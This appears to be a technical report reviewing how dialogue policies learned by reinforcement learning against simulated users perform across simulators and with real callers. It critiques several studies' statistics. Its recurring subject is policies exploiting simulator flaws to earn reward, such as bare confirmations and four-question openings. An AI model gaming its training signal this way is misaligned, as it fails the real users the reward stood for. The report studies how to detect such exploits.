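In the same-simulator test, the bigram policy averaged 129.9 points over 100 simulated dialogues, and the Levin and Pietquin policies scored higher. The best hand-coded system, BBN's, averaged 108.2 in conversations with people. In the notation of the first section, the comparison is between J_sim for one policy and J_real for another, so the difference includes the level gap. The bigram policy's 20 per cent lead over BBN's system could mean that it was better or that the simulated callers were easier.

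In the cross-simulator test, the bigram policy's average fell to 62.9 with the Pietquin user, far below BBN's 108.2, and it also did badly with the Levin user. The policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin users still performed well with the bigram user. Schatzmann and colleagues considered this promising because it suggested that a policy learned from a good simulator can carry over to other users.

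This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three policies scored about the same with the bigram user and the differences were not statistically significant. Testing with the bigram user therefore did not separate a policy that failed elsewhere from two that did not, so a good score with it is little evidence of a policy's quality. The researchers also compared each policy's expected return at the start of a dialogue, which was 9.01 for the Pietquin policy, 7.43 for the Levin policy and 4.64 for the bigram policy. They took this to confirm that better simulators produce more efficient policies, but each figure again comes from the simulated user that the policy was trained with.

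### Confirming without asking anything

The researchers went through the bigram policy's actions by hand to find out why it had failed. In many states it only confirmed a slot implicitly. It would say something like "You want to fly to Boston" and then wait, without asking a question.

The behaviour came from how the bigram model learns. In the corpus, an implicit confirmation usually shares a turn with a question, as in "You want to fly to Boston. On what date?", and the caller replies "On Friday". The model treats each act in a turn separately, so it counts this reply as an answer to both the confirmation and the question. If the system drops the question, the simulated user still replies, and the slot becomes confirmed.

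The Levin and Pietquin models impose more of the usual structure of a conversation. Their simulated users seldom reply to an implicit confirmation on its own, especially if the value is correct. When the user is silent, the policy gets stuck repeating the same action, because its state contains only the status of the slots and so does not change.

An example with invented probabilities shows how a small advantage in training can become a large loss with a different kind of user. One slot remains unconfirmed, and the booking is complete as soon as the user replies. A talkative simulated user replies to a bare implicit confirmation with probability 0.6, and a reticent one with probability 0.1. Both give a usable reply to an explicit confirmation with probability 0.5. If the system repeats its action until it gets a reply, the expected number of turns is one divided by the probability of a reply,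 and the expected undiscounted reward is 20 minus that number.

| | Talkative user | Reticent user |
|---|---|---|
| Expected turns, bare implicit confirmation | 1.7 | 10 |
| Expected turns, explicit confirmation | 2 | 2 |
| Expected reward, bare implicit confirmation | 18.3 | 10 |
| Expected reward, explicit confirmation | 18 | 18 |

Training with the talkative user selects the bare confirmation for a gain of 0.3 points, but the same choice loses 8 points with the reticent user. The loss grows if users can hang up. If one in ten did so after each turn without a usable reply, the bare confirmation would complete only 53 per cent of bookings with the reticent user and score 5.3 points, against 16.4 for the explicit one. With the talkative user, the bare confirmation would still score higher, at 17.2 against 16.4, so training would still select it.

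Schatzmann and colleagues attribute the bigram policy's poor score with the Pietquin user to turns wasted in this way. The spread of the scores supports their explanation, although a drop of 67 points is large for a penalty of one point per turn. They report an average of 62.9 ± 14.3 over 100 dialogues. If 14.3 is a standard error, as they state for the bigram policy's other score, the individual scores had a standard deviation of 143 points. Because the maximum score is about 197, a standard deviation that large requires at least one dialogue to have scored around −90 or lower. A score that low takes at least 90 system turns, far more than a real caller would have tolerated before hanging up.

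All three models were fitted to the same calls, so the low reply rate of the Levin and Pietquin users comes largely from the structure their designers built in. The case for calling the bare confirmation an exploit therefore depends on this structure being closer to how people behave. It very probably is here, since a person who hears a correct statement and no question has little reason to speak.

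### Asking for everything at once

The other suspicious behaviour was that all three policies began the call by requesting all four slots in one turn. On average, the learned policies requested more than 90 per cent of the unknown slots in each state. The hand-coded Communicator systems requested between 24 and 43 per cent, which would be one or two slots at a time when four were unknown.

The simulated users rewarded this because none of them modelled how hard it is to answer many questions at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a simulated user answers each question with probability 0.8, however many the system asks. A policy that asks for one slot at a time needs an average of 1.25 turns per slot, or 5 turns for all four. A policy that asks for everything and then repeats whatever is missing needs an average of 1.8 turns. If people answered only one question per turn, with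 the same probability, the combined question would also take 5 turns.

Schatzmann and colleagues also expected that a long list of questions would lower recognition accuracy, cause more misunderstandings and make callers more likely to hang up. The simulated users had learned their recognition errors from calls in which the systems asked for much less at a time, so the training data didn't show what happens when a caller tries to give four pieces of information at once. The researchers concluded that the high scores in the same-simulator test were at least partly due to the simulated users being too cooperative.

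Testing the policies on each other's simulated users did not reveal the problem. The bigram, Levin and Pietquin users responded differently to bare confirmations, so the bigram policy's score fell when it was tested on the other two. But all three responded similarly when asked several questions at once, so the four-slot opening earned its reward with each of them. A cross-simulator test can expose only those assumptions on which the simulators differ, and three models fitted to one corpus are likely to share gaps. The researchers found the opening by comparing the policies' actions with those of the hand-coded systems.

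Calling an unusual action an exploit requires a reason to think that people would respond to it differently from the simulated user. Simulation was used partly to find good strategies that no designer had written, and these would look unusual too. Some differences also have a harmless explanation. For example, the hand-coded systems used more implicit confirmations, relative to explicit ones, than the learned policies did. This was partly because the hand-coded systems kept repeating confirmed values to remind callers of what they had agreed, while the rules of the experiment barred the learned policies from mentioning a confirmed slot again.

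The researchers' inference that the four-slot opening would hurt performance with real callers is plausible but untested, because no person ever used these policies. Some callers might well answer "Where are you flying from and to, and when?" in one sentence. Others would give the destination and wait for the next question. No one knows how many points, if any, the opening would have lost with real callers.

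### Checking the policies against recorded calls

Schatzmann and colleagues wanted to test the learned policies without a simulated user or new trials with people. No system in the corpus had followed these policies, so the researchers asked whether the recorded calls that came closest to a learned policy were also the more successful ones.

For each recorded call, they compared every system action with the learned Q-values for that state. An action scored 1 if the policy ranked it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The similarity of the call to the policy is the average over its n actions:

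Sim = (1/n) Σ 1/rank(aᵢ)

A call whose four actions ranked first, second, fourth and first has a similarity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1)/4, or 0.69. Across the 643 calls, the correlation between similarity and the test score was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy, the same order as in the simulated tests. The researchers also tried two other measures of similarity, one based on the size of the Q-values and one on the overlap between the recorded action and the policy's preferred action. With both measures, all the correlations were positive and the Pietquin policy had the highest.

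These correlations are weak. Similarity accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the scores where the correlation is 0.28, and for less than 3 per cent where it is 0.16.

The statistical test of the bigram policy's correlation also appears to contain a mistake. Schatzmann and colleagues write that 0.16 is not significant at the 95 per cent level because it is below 0.195, and they treat this as a sign of the policy's low quality. For a sample of n independent calls, the threshold is

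r = t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t is about 1.96 in large samples and slightly more in small ones. A threshold of 0.195 corresponds to a sample of about 100. For 643 calls it would be 0.077, and 0.16 would be clearly significant. The calls were not fully independent, however, because the 97 callers made several each. If calls by the same person tend to go equally well or badly, the effective sample is smaller than 643. In the extreme case, in which each caller counts only once, the threshold would be about 0.20, close to the published one. The paper gives 643 as its sample size and makes no such adjustment, so its stated reason for dismissing the bigram policy's correlation does not hold.

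Even a significant correlation between similarity to the policy and a call's score would not show that following the policy makes calls succeed. When a call goes smoothly, the system asks for what it does not know, confirms what it does and finishes quickly. When the line is poor or the caller is confused, it has to go back and repeat itself, and a learned policy would probably rank many of those actions low. Similarity and score then both fall, however good or bad the policy is. The strongest result that Schatzmann and colleagues report, a correlation of 0.58 with the Pietquin policy, is especially open to this explanation because it comes from the 132 calls to the Carnegie Mellon system alone. That system presumably followed much the same rules in every call, so most of the variation in similarity must have come from how the calls went.

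The method also provides little evidence about actions that the recorded systems rarely or never took. Schatzmann and colleagues called it a good cross-check that a policy "is not merely exploiting the short-comings of the user simulation model". But the Pietquin policy, which did best on this check, opened every call by requesting all four slots. The check could not penalise this because no system in the corpus did the same. Schatzmann and colleagues left open whether the method could predict performance with real callers.

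### Faults found in n-gram simulators

Frampton's thesis reports a similar inspection. He trained policies to fill and confirm three slots using 4-gram and 5-gram user simulators, also built from Communicator data, and then studied the policies' actions state by state.

On rare occasions, the real Communicator systems seemed unable to fill a slot however often they asked, for example because the recogniser could not process the caller's accent. Frampton wanted a policy that would recognise this, give up on the slot and search the database with the information it had. He planned to include the dialogue's length in the state and to give some reward for a partly completed task. Preliminary training runs showed that the plan could not work with these simulators, because their simulated users never produced a slot that was impossible to fill. The simulators' memory is too short to represent a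 difficulty that lasts for a whole call.

He then tested six policies on 1,000 simulated dialogues each, and every dialogue ended with all three slots confirmed. The policies could have handed the caller to a human operator, for a penalty of 50 points, but persistence was never hopeless with these simulated users. A policy trained on them learns that trying again always succeeds eventually, so it would keep asking a real caller whom the recogniser cannot understand.

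Frampton also found behaviour that looks like simulator exploitation but has another cause. The state used by one of his policies included only whether each slot was empty, filled or confirmed. When a user's reply left these unchanged, the policy repeated its last question or confirmation 91 per cent of the time. It averaged 2.5 stalled turns per dialogue, compared with 1.1 for a policy whose state also included the last user and system acts. Initial difficulties were about equally common with both policies. The repetition also frustrated real users in later trials.

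This repetition lost points in simulation too, so it was not an exploit. The policy averaged 51.6 points against 59.5 for the better-informed one. Its state did not change after a failed question, so it could not choose a different action the second time. Adding information to the state fixed this, which a better simulated user would not have done. The better-informed policy usually repeated the question if the recogniser had picked up nothing, perhaps because of a slammed door, and usually moved to another slot if the reply seemed off the subject. Frampton judged this sensible, since repeating a question to an irritated caller tends to produce over-articulated speech and more recognition errors.

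He could not explain one of the better-informed policy's choices. When the system had asked for the third slot and the simulated user instead repeated the value of the second, the policy asked for the second slot again. It might have learned to handle a caller who is correcting a mistake, or it might have adapted to a defect in the simulator, because n-gram users also repeat values when they do not keep track of what they have already given. The state occurred fewer than 25 times in 50,000 training dialogues, so it would hardly have affected performance.

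Another of Frampton's comparisons shows why average scores cannot replace this kind of inspection. In some training runs but not others, an implicit confirmation counted as successful even if the system could not understand the user's reply. This rule made no significant difference to the test scores, but it changed what the policy with the simplest state did in certain situations, for better in some and for worse in others, and the effects apparently cancelled out. For example, if the system said "So you are leaving on 26 June. Where do you want to go?" and got an unintelligible answer, the date counted as confirmed under this rule. If a destination was already on record, the policy then explicitly confirmed it as though the user had just supplied it, when it would have done better to ask again.

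### How often it happened

The table lists the behaviours that these two works trace to a fault in the simulated user.

| Behaviour | Simulated users | Why it earned reward | How the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting all four slots in one turn | Bigram, Levin, Pietquin | The users coped with any number of questions | Comparing the policies' actions with those of hand-coded systems |
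| Confirming implicitly without a question | Bigram | The user replied although nobody had asked anything | Cross-simulator test, followed by manual analysis of the policy |
| Never giving up on a slot | 4-gram, 5-gram | Every slot could eventually be filled | Preliminary training runs, compared with knowledge of the real calls |

The evidence for the last of these is less direct. Frampton identified the fault in the simulator and dropped the experiment that depended on it, but he did not show that the fault caused a policy to fail with people.

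None of these studies reports how often training produced an exploit. All three policies in the 2005 experiment opened with four questions and one relied on bare confirmations, but they shared a task, a corpus and a reward function, so the counts cannot be generalised. The list is also probably incomplete, because it contains only behaviour that somebody noticed and wrote up, and most groups published scores without describing closely what their policies did.

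### What a developer could do about it

In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Paek (2006) of Microsoft Research drew on the 2005 experiment to assess whether learned policies were ready for commercial use. He called testing a policy on the simulated user that had trained it "essentially cheating". He reported no new exploits and described his conclusions as opinions.

He also considered the usual comparison with hand-coded systems unfair, because researchers trained their own policy to maximise a particular reward and then used that reward to judge a system that was not built to maximise it. If the hand-coded system confirms values whose confidence falls below some threshold, for instance, the researchers should first tune that threshold to the same reward. The objection also applies to the 2005 experiment, since nobody had designed the four Communicator systems to maximise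 the 25-point score.

Paek's main concern was control. If a customer complains about something a hand-written policy does, the developer can find the condition responsible and change it. In a learned policy, the actions depend on one another through the values of later states. Changing one action that comes after several turns of a call may require a different reward, state, transition model or discount factor, any of which can alter the system's behaviour elsewhere. Adding a variable to the state requires relearning the whole policy.

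He expected developers to resist for this reason, and pointed to their preference for hand-written grammars over statistical language models in speech recognition. The statistical models had been available for longer, but developers could predict the effect of changing a grammar. Paek and Pieraccini returned to the question in *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (2008), from the point of view of companies that run commercial systems.

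Paek nevertheless thought that reinforcement learning was the best hope for automating dialogue management, and that a learned policy could be valuable as a first draft. Developers who edit the draft by hand can no longer guarantee that it is optimal, but he argued that this matters little if the training data were limited, because the policy was only ever optimal for those data. The same reasoning applies to a simulated user with known faults. A developer reading the bigram policy would first have to recognise implicit confirmations without a question as a fault, but could then easily add a rule forbidding them and train again, just as Schatzmann and colleagues had forbidden the system to request a slot it already knew.

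## Testing the policy on other simulated users and noise levels

A developer training a policy does not know exactly who will call or how noisy the lines will be. One precaution is to build several simulated conditions, train a policy in each, and test every policy in all of them. Four conditions give 16 average scores, one for each pairing of policy and test condition.

Some conditions are harder than others, so the scores need to be compared within one test condition. A policy may average 70 with helpful callers and 30 with unhelpful ones and still be the best available for both. If J_j(p_i) is the average return in condition j of the policy trained in condition i, the loss from having trained in the wrong condition is

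J_j(p_j) − J_j(p_i).

This is the training loss from the first section, with simulated condition j in place of real people.

### Cooperative and uncooperative users

Lemon and Liu (2007) ran this experiment in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, using a system that had to fill three slots. Eight binary variables described the dialogue (whether each slot was filled, whether each was confirmed, whether the user had just said "yes", and whether the user had just said "no"), which gives 256 states. The system had five kinds of action, and each policy trained for about 8,000 dialogues.

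Both simulated users react only to the system's last act, as a bigram user does. The cooperative one draws its reply from probabilities estimated from the Communicator corpus. The uncooperative one gives every possible reply with the same probability, so it is as likely to stay silent as to answer. Lemon and Liu intended it to represent one end of a range of possible behaviour, not to be realistic.

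The noise level affected the reward, which was a completion value minus 5 points per turn. The completion value is the probability, in per cent, that the system's results include what the user wanted. In low noise, a confirmed slot is always correct and an unconfirmed one is correct 80 per cent of the time. If errors in the three slots are independent, presenting results without any confirmation earns about 51 points (0.8³ = 0.512), and confirming all three slots first earns 100, before the deduction for turns.

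Each column of the table is a training condition and each row is a test condition, with 1,000 test dialogues per cell. The figures in brackets show the difference from the result of the policy trained for that test condition.

| Tested with | Trained: cooperative, low noise | Trained: cooperative, high noise | Trained: uncooperative, low noise | Trained: uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
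| Cooperative, low noise | 73.66 | 74.72 (+1.06) | 54.86 (−18.80) | 54.48 (−19.18) |
| Cooperative, high noise | 49.64 (−0.44) | 50.08 | 21.07 (−29.01) | 25.36 (−24.72) |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 23.67 (−13.95) | 27.84 (−9.78) | 37.62 | 39.37 (+1.75) |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 9.99 (−0.23) | 14.40 (+4.18) | 8.93 (−1.29) | 10.22 |
| Average | 39.24 | 41.76 | 30.62 | 32.36 |

The policy trained with cooperative users in high noise has the best average score, 41.76, and the best score in every test condition except uncooperative users in low noise. However, the average weights all four conditions equally, and two of them use a simulated user that no real caller resembles.

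The type of user in training affected test scores far more than the noise level did. Changing the noise level never moved a score by more than 4.4 points. Changing the type of user moved it by 11 to 29 points, except in tests with uncooperative users in high noise, where every policy did badly.

Lemon and Liu's table does not support their further conclusion that policies trained on uncooperative users perform well with cooperative ones "but not vice versa". In low noise, the policy trained on uncooperative users loses 18.80 points with cooperative users, and the policy trained on cooperative users loses 13.95 points with uncooperative ones. In high noise, the first loss is 24.72 points, while the policy trained on cooperative users beats the one trained on uncooperative users by 4.18 points with uncooperative users. With cooperative users in high noise, a hand-coded policy averaged 36.43,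 well above the 21.07 and 25.36 of the two policies trained on uncooperative users.

The claim probably rests on the raw scores. A policy earned 37.62 with the users it was trained on and 54.86 with cooperative ones, but cooperative users are easier for every policy, so the higher score doesn't show that it transferred well. Ai (2009) repeats the claim in a doctoral thesis, *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development*, with novices and experts in place of uncooperative and cooperative users.

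The uncooperative user trains policies badly, probably because its reply does not depend on what the system has just done. Asking for the date is no more likely to produce a date than asking for anything else. A policy can learn from this user what to do with a reply and when to give up, but it can't learn which question gets which answer, which is the most useful thing to know with a cooperative caller.

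Lemon and Liu call it surprising that in three of the four test conditions, the best policy was one trained in a different condition. The optimal policy for a condition would do at least as well there as any other, so training had failed to find it in those three. Perhaps 8,000 dialogues were too few, especially with a user whose random replies often make a good action look bad. The scores on the table's diagonal, where policies were tested in the condition they were trained in, are therefore not always the best possible, and some of the losses in the table are larger than they appear. The significance tests don't help much here, because they cover variation between test dialogues but not between training runs, and a second run could easily have shifted a policy's score by a point or two.

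### Training in noise

Based on the experiment, Lemon and Liu advise training in high noise if the conditions of use are unknown. Between policies trained with the same type of user, the high-noise policy scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average with cooperative training users and 1.7 with uncooperative ones. In the eighth, it scored only 0.38 points lower. Lemon and Liu single out the four comparisons in which the training and test users were of the same type. Three of these differences were significant at the 5 per cent level, but the one for cooperative users in high noise was not (p = 0.37).

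So high-noise training did almost no harm, but it didn't help much either. The reward partly explains this. Even in low noise, confirming all three slots is worth about 49 points, enough to offset the penalty for nearly ten turns, so a good policy confirms everything at both noise levels. A larger penalty for unconfirmed slots may simply have made this easier to learn in the same number of dialogues. The noise setting also seems to have changed only the score at the end of a call, not the call itself. If so, the experiment tests how much a policy should confirm, but not whether it can recover when the recogniser mishears a confirmation.

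Gašić, Keizer and colleagues (2008), in *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise*, trained their Cambridge-built tourist-information system with an agenda-based simulated user. An error model corrupted the user's acts at a rate they could set. They began training without errors and continued until the policy stopped improving. They then raised the error rate, allowed the policy to distinguish more belief states, and ran more dialogues, repeating these steps up to the highest noise level. The schedule took about 100,000 dialogues.

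They regarded the noise as a form of exploration, in addition to the random actions that the program took 10 per cent of the time. A misheard act leads to dialogue states that would not occur in a conversation without errors, and the policy then gets practice at recovering from them.

The benefit of training with rising noise depended on how many interpretations of each utterance the recogniser passed to the policy. When the policy received only the most likely interpretation, preliminary tests found little difference between training without noise and training with rising noise. When it received the two most likely interpretations, the policy trained with rising noise succeeded significantly more often at high error rates. Presumably the second interpretation is never useful during training without noise, so the policy doesn't learn to use it.

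The two trained policies had broadly similar average rewards at all error rates. With the usual reward of +20 for success and −1 per turn, a gain of five percentage points in success rate offsets one extra turn, so the more robust policy probably held longer conversations.

Only the errors changed in this comparison; the simulated user stayed the same. Gašić and colleagues then held a trial with 36 people at three levels of background noise, but they did not include the policy trained without noise, and the 432 dialogues were too few to break down by noise level. They estimated that they would need at least ten times as many, and the trial had already taken about 30 days of work. The evidence for training in noise therefore comes from simulated users.

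### Realism against coverage

A simulated user fitted closely to a small corpus will mostly repeat what the people in it did, so a policy trained with it gets little practice in rare situations. A more erratic user covers more situations but behaves less like a person. In *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, Ai, Tetreault and Litman (2007) used a spoken physics tutoring system to test whether coverage or realism matters more.

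The corpus consisted of 130 dialogues with 26 students. The system judged automatically whether each answer was correct, and human annotators had marked whether the student sounded certain. After each answer, the policy chose between strong feedback, which states clearly whether the answer is right ("This is great!"), and weak feedback, which does not comment or offers only a mild "well". The aim was to make students more certain over the whole dialogue. In the simplest version, the state contained only whether the latest answer was correct and the percentage of wrong answers so far, and a dialogue earned +100 if its share of certain answers was above the median and −100 if it was below.

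Ai and colleagues built three simulated students, all of which replied with answers taken from the corpus:

- The probabilistic student looks at the tutor's question and feedback and chooses between four types of answer (correct or incorrect, certain or uncertain) with the frequencies found in the corpus.
- The totally random student picks any answer from the entire corpus, whatever the question.
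- The restricted random student answers the question, but chooses each of the four types with equal probability.

Each of the three training sets held 40,000 dialogues with the original tutor, and the researchers learned a policy from each set. They then tested each policy in 500 dialogues with the probabilistic student. The threshold was the original tutor's median, so 250 of 500 dialogues with that tutor would have been above it. With the restricted random policy, 390 dialogues were above it, compared with 222 for the probabilistic policy and 192 for the totally random policy.

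The policy trained on the most realistic student thus did worse than the tutor it was meant to improve, even though it was tested on that same student. Ai and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the data. About a quarter of the possible dialogue states (25.8 per cent) never occurred in the corpus, and the probabilistic student seldom entered them. Of the states that were common in testing, 76 per cent had also been common in training with the restricted random student, 70 per cent with the probabilistic one and 65 per cent with the totally random one. The totally random student got 90 per cent of its answers wrong and spent its time deep in the tutor's remedial questions, which the test dialogues rarely reached.

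The order of these percentages matches the order of the scores, but a six-point difference in coverage is a weak explanation for a jump from 222 to 390. A further problem, which Ai and colleagues do not discuss, is that the restricted random student is by design equally likely to be certain after strong or weak feedback. A policy trained on it cannot learn how feedback affects certainty, however thoroughly the student covers the states. Any preference the policy acquired must have come from chance or from side effects, such as wrong answers lengthening a dialogue. The resulting rule was to give strong feedback if the student had just made a mistake and had got more than half the answers wrong, and weak feedback otherwise. This rule suited the probabilistic student, but its success is poor evidence that random students are good for training.

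The size of the advantage also depends on the measure. The researchers repeated the experiment with a richer state and with a reward proportional to the share of certain answers. The restricted random policy did best in all four combinations of state and reward when judged by dialogues above the median. It did significantly better on the average share of certain answers in only one combination, with 46 per cent against 36 for both of the others. With the proportional reward, all three policies raised the average from 35 per cent to between 40 and 41 per cent, with no significant difference between them.

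Ai's thesis extended the experiment by testing on a new, more realistic simulated student, whose chance of answering correctly depends on how it did on the last question about the same piece of physics. The order did not change in this test.

| Simulated student used in training | Dialogues above the median, 2007 test | Dialogues above the median, 2009 test |
|---|---|---|
| Most realistic (added in 2009) | – | 240 |
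| Simpler realistic model | 222 | 227 |
| Totally random | 192 | 183 |
| Restricted random | 390 | 413 |

The thesis gives the same rule for the restricted random policy as the earlier paper, so 413 is the result of a second test of that rule, not a second, independent case of a random student training a good policy.

Ai also tested whether the restricted random student worked because it resembled a weak student. It answered half the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the realistic students. She made versions of the simpler realistic student that were correct 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and the policies trained on them placed between 202 and 233 dialogues above the median. A low rate of correct answers was therefore not the cause. She did not control for the other difference, which is that the restricted random student was certain in half its answers and the realistic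 students in only about a third.

Ai and Litman (2011), in *Comparing user simulations for dialogue strategy learning*, still concluded that a restricted random simulation can outperform realistic ones and that developers may not need to build realistic ones. For testing, however, Ai wanted a realistic simulated user. Developers adjust a system based on test results, and an erratic simulated user could make the system look bad by putting it in situations it was never meant to handle.

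Lemon and Liu's uncooperative user also behaved randomly, and it trained the worst policies for cooperative callers. The two results may differ because of how each experiment explored new situations. In the tutor experiment, the researchers learned a policy from dialogues with a tutor that followed fixed rules, so new situations could arise only if the student did something unusual. Lemon and Liu's learning program tried out actions itself, in a space of just 256 states, so an erratic user could help it much less. Most of the work in this report resembles Lemon and Liu's experiment. Ai and colleagues left open whether their result would hold for a program that learns while talking to the simulated user.

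A third experiment suggests that the value of variety depends on the policy's purpose. *Learning Dialogue Strategies from Older and Younger Simulated Users* (Georgila, Wolters and Moore, 2010) used 447 dialogues in which 50 people booked health-care appointments. A researcher secretly played the system and had everyone choose the type of professional, then the half-day, then the time. The older participants, aged 50 to 85, often volunteered details before the system asked for them. The simulated older users had 389 distinct acts, and the simulated younger users, based on people aged 18 to 30, had 125 of those.

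The researchers trained policies on each group of simulated users with two rewards and tested every policy on both groups. One reward imposed a penalty of 500 points for taking the slots in the wrong order, and the other allowed any order. They scored all the policies by the second reward. Averaged over both rewards, the two groups produced about equally good policies. With the strict reward, training on younger users gave scores about 20 points higher, and with the flexible reward, training on older users gave scores about 15 points higher. Although the older users covered more kinds of behavior, most of them did not keep to the fixed order, which made a strict policy harder to learn. The younger users gave policies few chances to learn how to handle unrequested information.

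### Two simulators from one corpus

Some cross-simulator tests were easy to pass. Frampton and Lemon (2006), in *Learning more effective dialogue strategies using limited dialogue move features*, trained a policy with a 4-gram simulated user and tested it with a 5-gram one, then did the reverse. Lemon and Liu report that the policies worked well in both directions, but they point out that both simulators came from the same Communicator data and so did not represent different kinds of user or different noise.

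The two simulators are even more alike than their common source implies. When the corpus doesn't contain the sequence of the last four acts, the 5-gram user falls back on the last three and behaves exactly like the 4-gram user. The 118 acts that Georgila and colleagues distinguished allow about 194 million sequences of four, so this must happen often, even though some sequences are much more common than others.

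The test therefore checked whether the policy had adapted to the exact length of the simulator's memory. It could not have exposed the fault that Frampton later described, which is that neither simulator ever produces a slot that is impossible to fill.

Another precaution was to split the corpus and build the training and test simulated users from different parts. Lemon and Liu mention that Henderson and colleagues did this with the Communicator data. Like a held-out sample in statistics, it protects against a policy that depends on accidents of particular dialogues. It does not help with anything the recorded systems never tried or the simulator's design leaves out, since both parts have the same gaps.

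### Which errors a held-out simulator can reveal

Testing policies on each other's training conditions can expose one kind of failure even if the simulators are unrealistic. If one policy outperforms a second policy on the condition the second was trained for, the second policy is not optimal even on its own simulator, and the developer should train it for longer or change the learning method. Examples are three of the four rows in Lemon and Liu's table and the probabilistic policy's 222 against the original tutor's 250.

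Testing on a held-out simulator may not reveal that a policy exploits its training simulator. If the policy relies on an assumption about users built into the training simulator, the result depends on how closely the held-out simulator shares that assumption.

| Assumption in the training simulator | Assumption in the held-out simulator | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| False | True | The score falls and exposes the exploit |
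| False | False in the same way | The score holds up and the exploit goes unnoticed |
| True | False | The score falls although the policy would suit people |

The bigram policy's bare confirmations, which failed with the Pietquin user in 2005, are an example of the first case, and Frampton's n-gram users are an example of the second. Lemon and Liu's uncooperative user is probably an example of the third. The cooperative low-noise policy lost 13.95 points with it, but a developer would be wrong to reject the policy for this, because callers do not choose their replies at random. A lower score is not enough to reject a policy, but it is a reason to inspect the policy's actions with that user and ask which of the two simulators is closer to people.

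The held-out simulator is most useful if it differs from the training simulator in structure as well as probabilities, and if its data come from another system. The developer also has to choose the policy without it. If a developer trains twenty policies and keeps the one that scores highest on the held-out simulator, that score is biased upwards for the same reason as a training score, and the selection favours policies that happen to benefit from the held-out simulator's errors.

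Even a full table of tests can miss an error that all the tests share. In all 16 cells of Lemon and Liu's table, a policy that asks the same question ten times in a row would lose 5 points a turn, but neither simulated user would become more likely to hang up.

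## Trials with people: what happened to simulator-trained policies

Only trials with people can reveal the errors that all simulated users share, and researchers ran hardly any such trials before the mid-2000s. When Lemon, Georgila and Henderson reported theirs in *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users* (2006), they knew of only one earlier learned policy that people had tried, which was trained on real calls for a system called NJFun. Over the next few years, groups in Edinburgh and Cambridge tested a series of policies with people. Most of these policies had been trained with simulated users.

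### What a fair trial holds fixed

A trial usually compares a learned policy with a hand-written one. Differences in performance can be attributed to the policies only if both use the same recogniser, language understanding, database, synthesiser and way of presenting results. The tasks should be equally hard, and half the people should start with each policy, because people get better at using a system with practice. The hand-written policy should also be strong, which turned out to be the hardest condition to meet.

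Two policies tested with the same recogniser can still face different numbers of recognition errors, because a policy that annoys callers may change how they speak and so cause more mistakes. These extra errors are an effect of the policy and should count in its results. Some trials avoided speech recognition by having users type or by having a person interpret their speech. This isolates the policy's decisions but hides any recognition errors those decisions would have caused.

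The number of people matters as well as the number of dialogues. If n dialogues come from people who each hold m of them, and results from the same person have a correlation of ρ, an average over all the dialogues is only as reliable as one over

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent dialogues. With 204 dialogues, 12 per person and a correlation of 0.2, this is about 64. Letting everyone try both policies recovers part of the loss, because a person who finds every system difficult then lowers both averages.

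### A music player trained on Wizard-of-Oz data

In *Learning Effective Multimodal Dialogue Strategies from Wizard-of-Oz data* (2008), Rieser and Lemon trained a policy for an in-car music player when no such system existed to supply a corpus. They describe this work more fully in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* (2011).

In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, a hidden person (the wizard) plays the system while the subjects believe they are talking to a machine. In this one, six wizards served 21 subjects, who searched for music while steering a driving simulator. To imitate recognition errors, a program deleted words from 40 per cent of the utterances before the wizards read them. The wizards chose freely whether to ask another question, read out the results or show a list on the screen. The corpus therefore contained more varied system behaviour than recordings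 of a single hand-written policy would have. But the corpus was small, and people are better than machines at guessing the meaning of a damaged sentence.

The simulated users were based on only 177 annotated replies. In a bigram model, a quarter of the possible combinations of system act and user reply had never occurred. Rieser and Lemon therefore built a cluster-based simulator, which pools the replies to similar system acts:

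P(u | a) ≈ P(u | c(a)),

where c(a) is the cluster that contains system act a. A clustering algorithm sorted six system acts into three clusters according to their purpose and form. Questions went with implicit confirmations, explicit confirmations with requests to repeat, and spoken lists with lists on the screen. As a result, the simulated user reacts to a list in the same way whether it hears or sees it. A policy can't learn from such a user which kind of list to present, so it has to learn this from the reward.

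For testing, they used a bigram model that adds one to every count so that no reply has a probability of zero. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), to measure how far each simulator's reply probabilities Q were from the observed probabilities P. It is zero if the two are identical. The divergence was 0.095 for the cluster-based simulator, 0.087 for the bigram model and 0.43 for a user that replied at random. The cluster-based simulator and the bigram model were thus about equally close to the same 177 replies, so testing on the bigram model could do little to reveal errors in those data.

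The reward came from the subjects' questionnaires. A regression on how easy they found the task gave a penalty of 20.2 for each turn and credit for completing the task and presenting results well. For lists on the screen, the researchers fitted a curve that peaked at about 15 items.

For comparison, they built a policy that imitated the average wizard. Their learning programs found no pattern in when the wizards presented results, so the policy presented them at random in 48 per cent of cases and otherwise followed hand-written rules. It read out lists of up to three items and showed longer lists on the screen, however long they were.

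The learned policy was trained on about 20,000 simulated dialogues. Both policies were then tested in 500 dialogues with the test simulator and 204 with 17 people, who typed their requests and used each policy for six tasks.

| Average per dialogue | Imitation, simulated | Imitation, people | Learned, simulated | Learned, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System turns | 8.42 | 5.86 | 5.90 | 5.07 |
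| Items shown on screen | 61.4 | 52.2 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Reward | −1,741.3 | −628.2 | 44.1 | 37.6 |

The learned policy did better than the imitation policy in simulation, and people also preferred it. They rated the ease of the task at 5.51 out of 7 with the learned policy and 4.78 with the imitation policy. The three ratings of timing and presentation and the one of future use also favored the learned policy. People's performance on the driving task did not change significantly.

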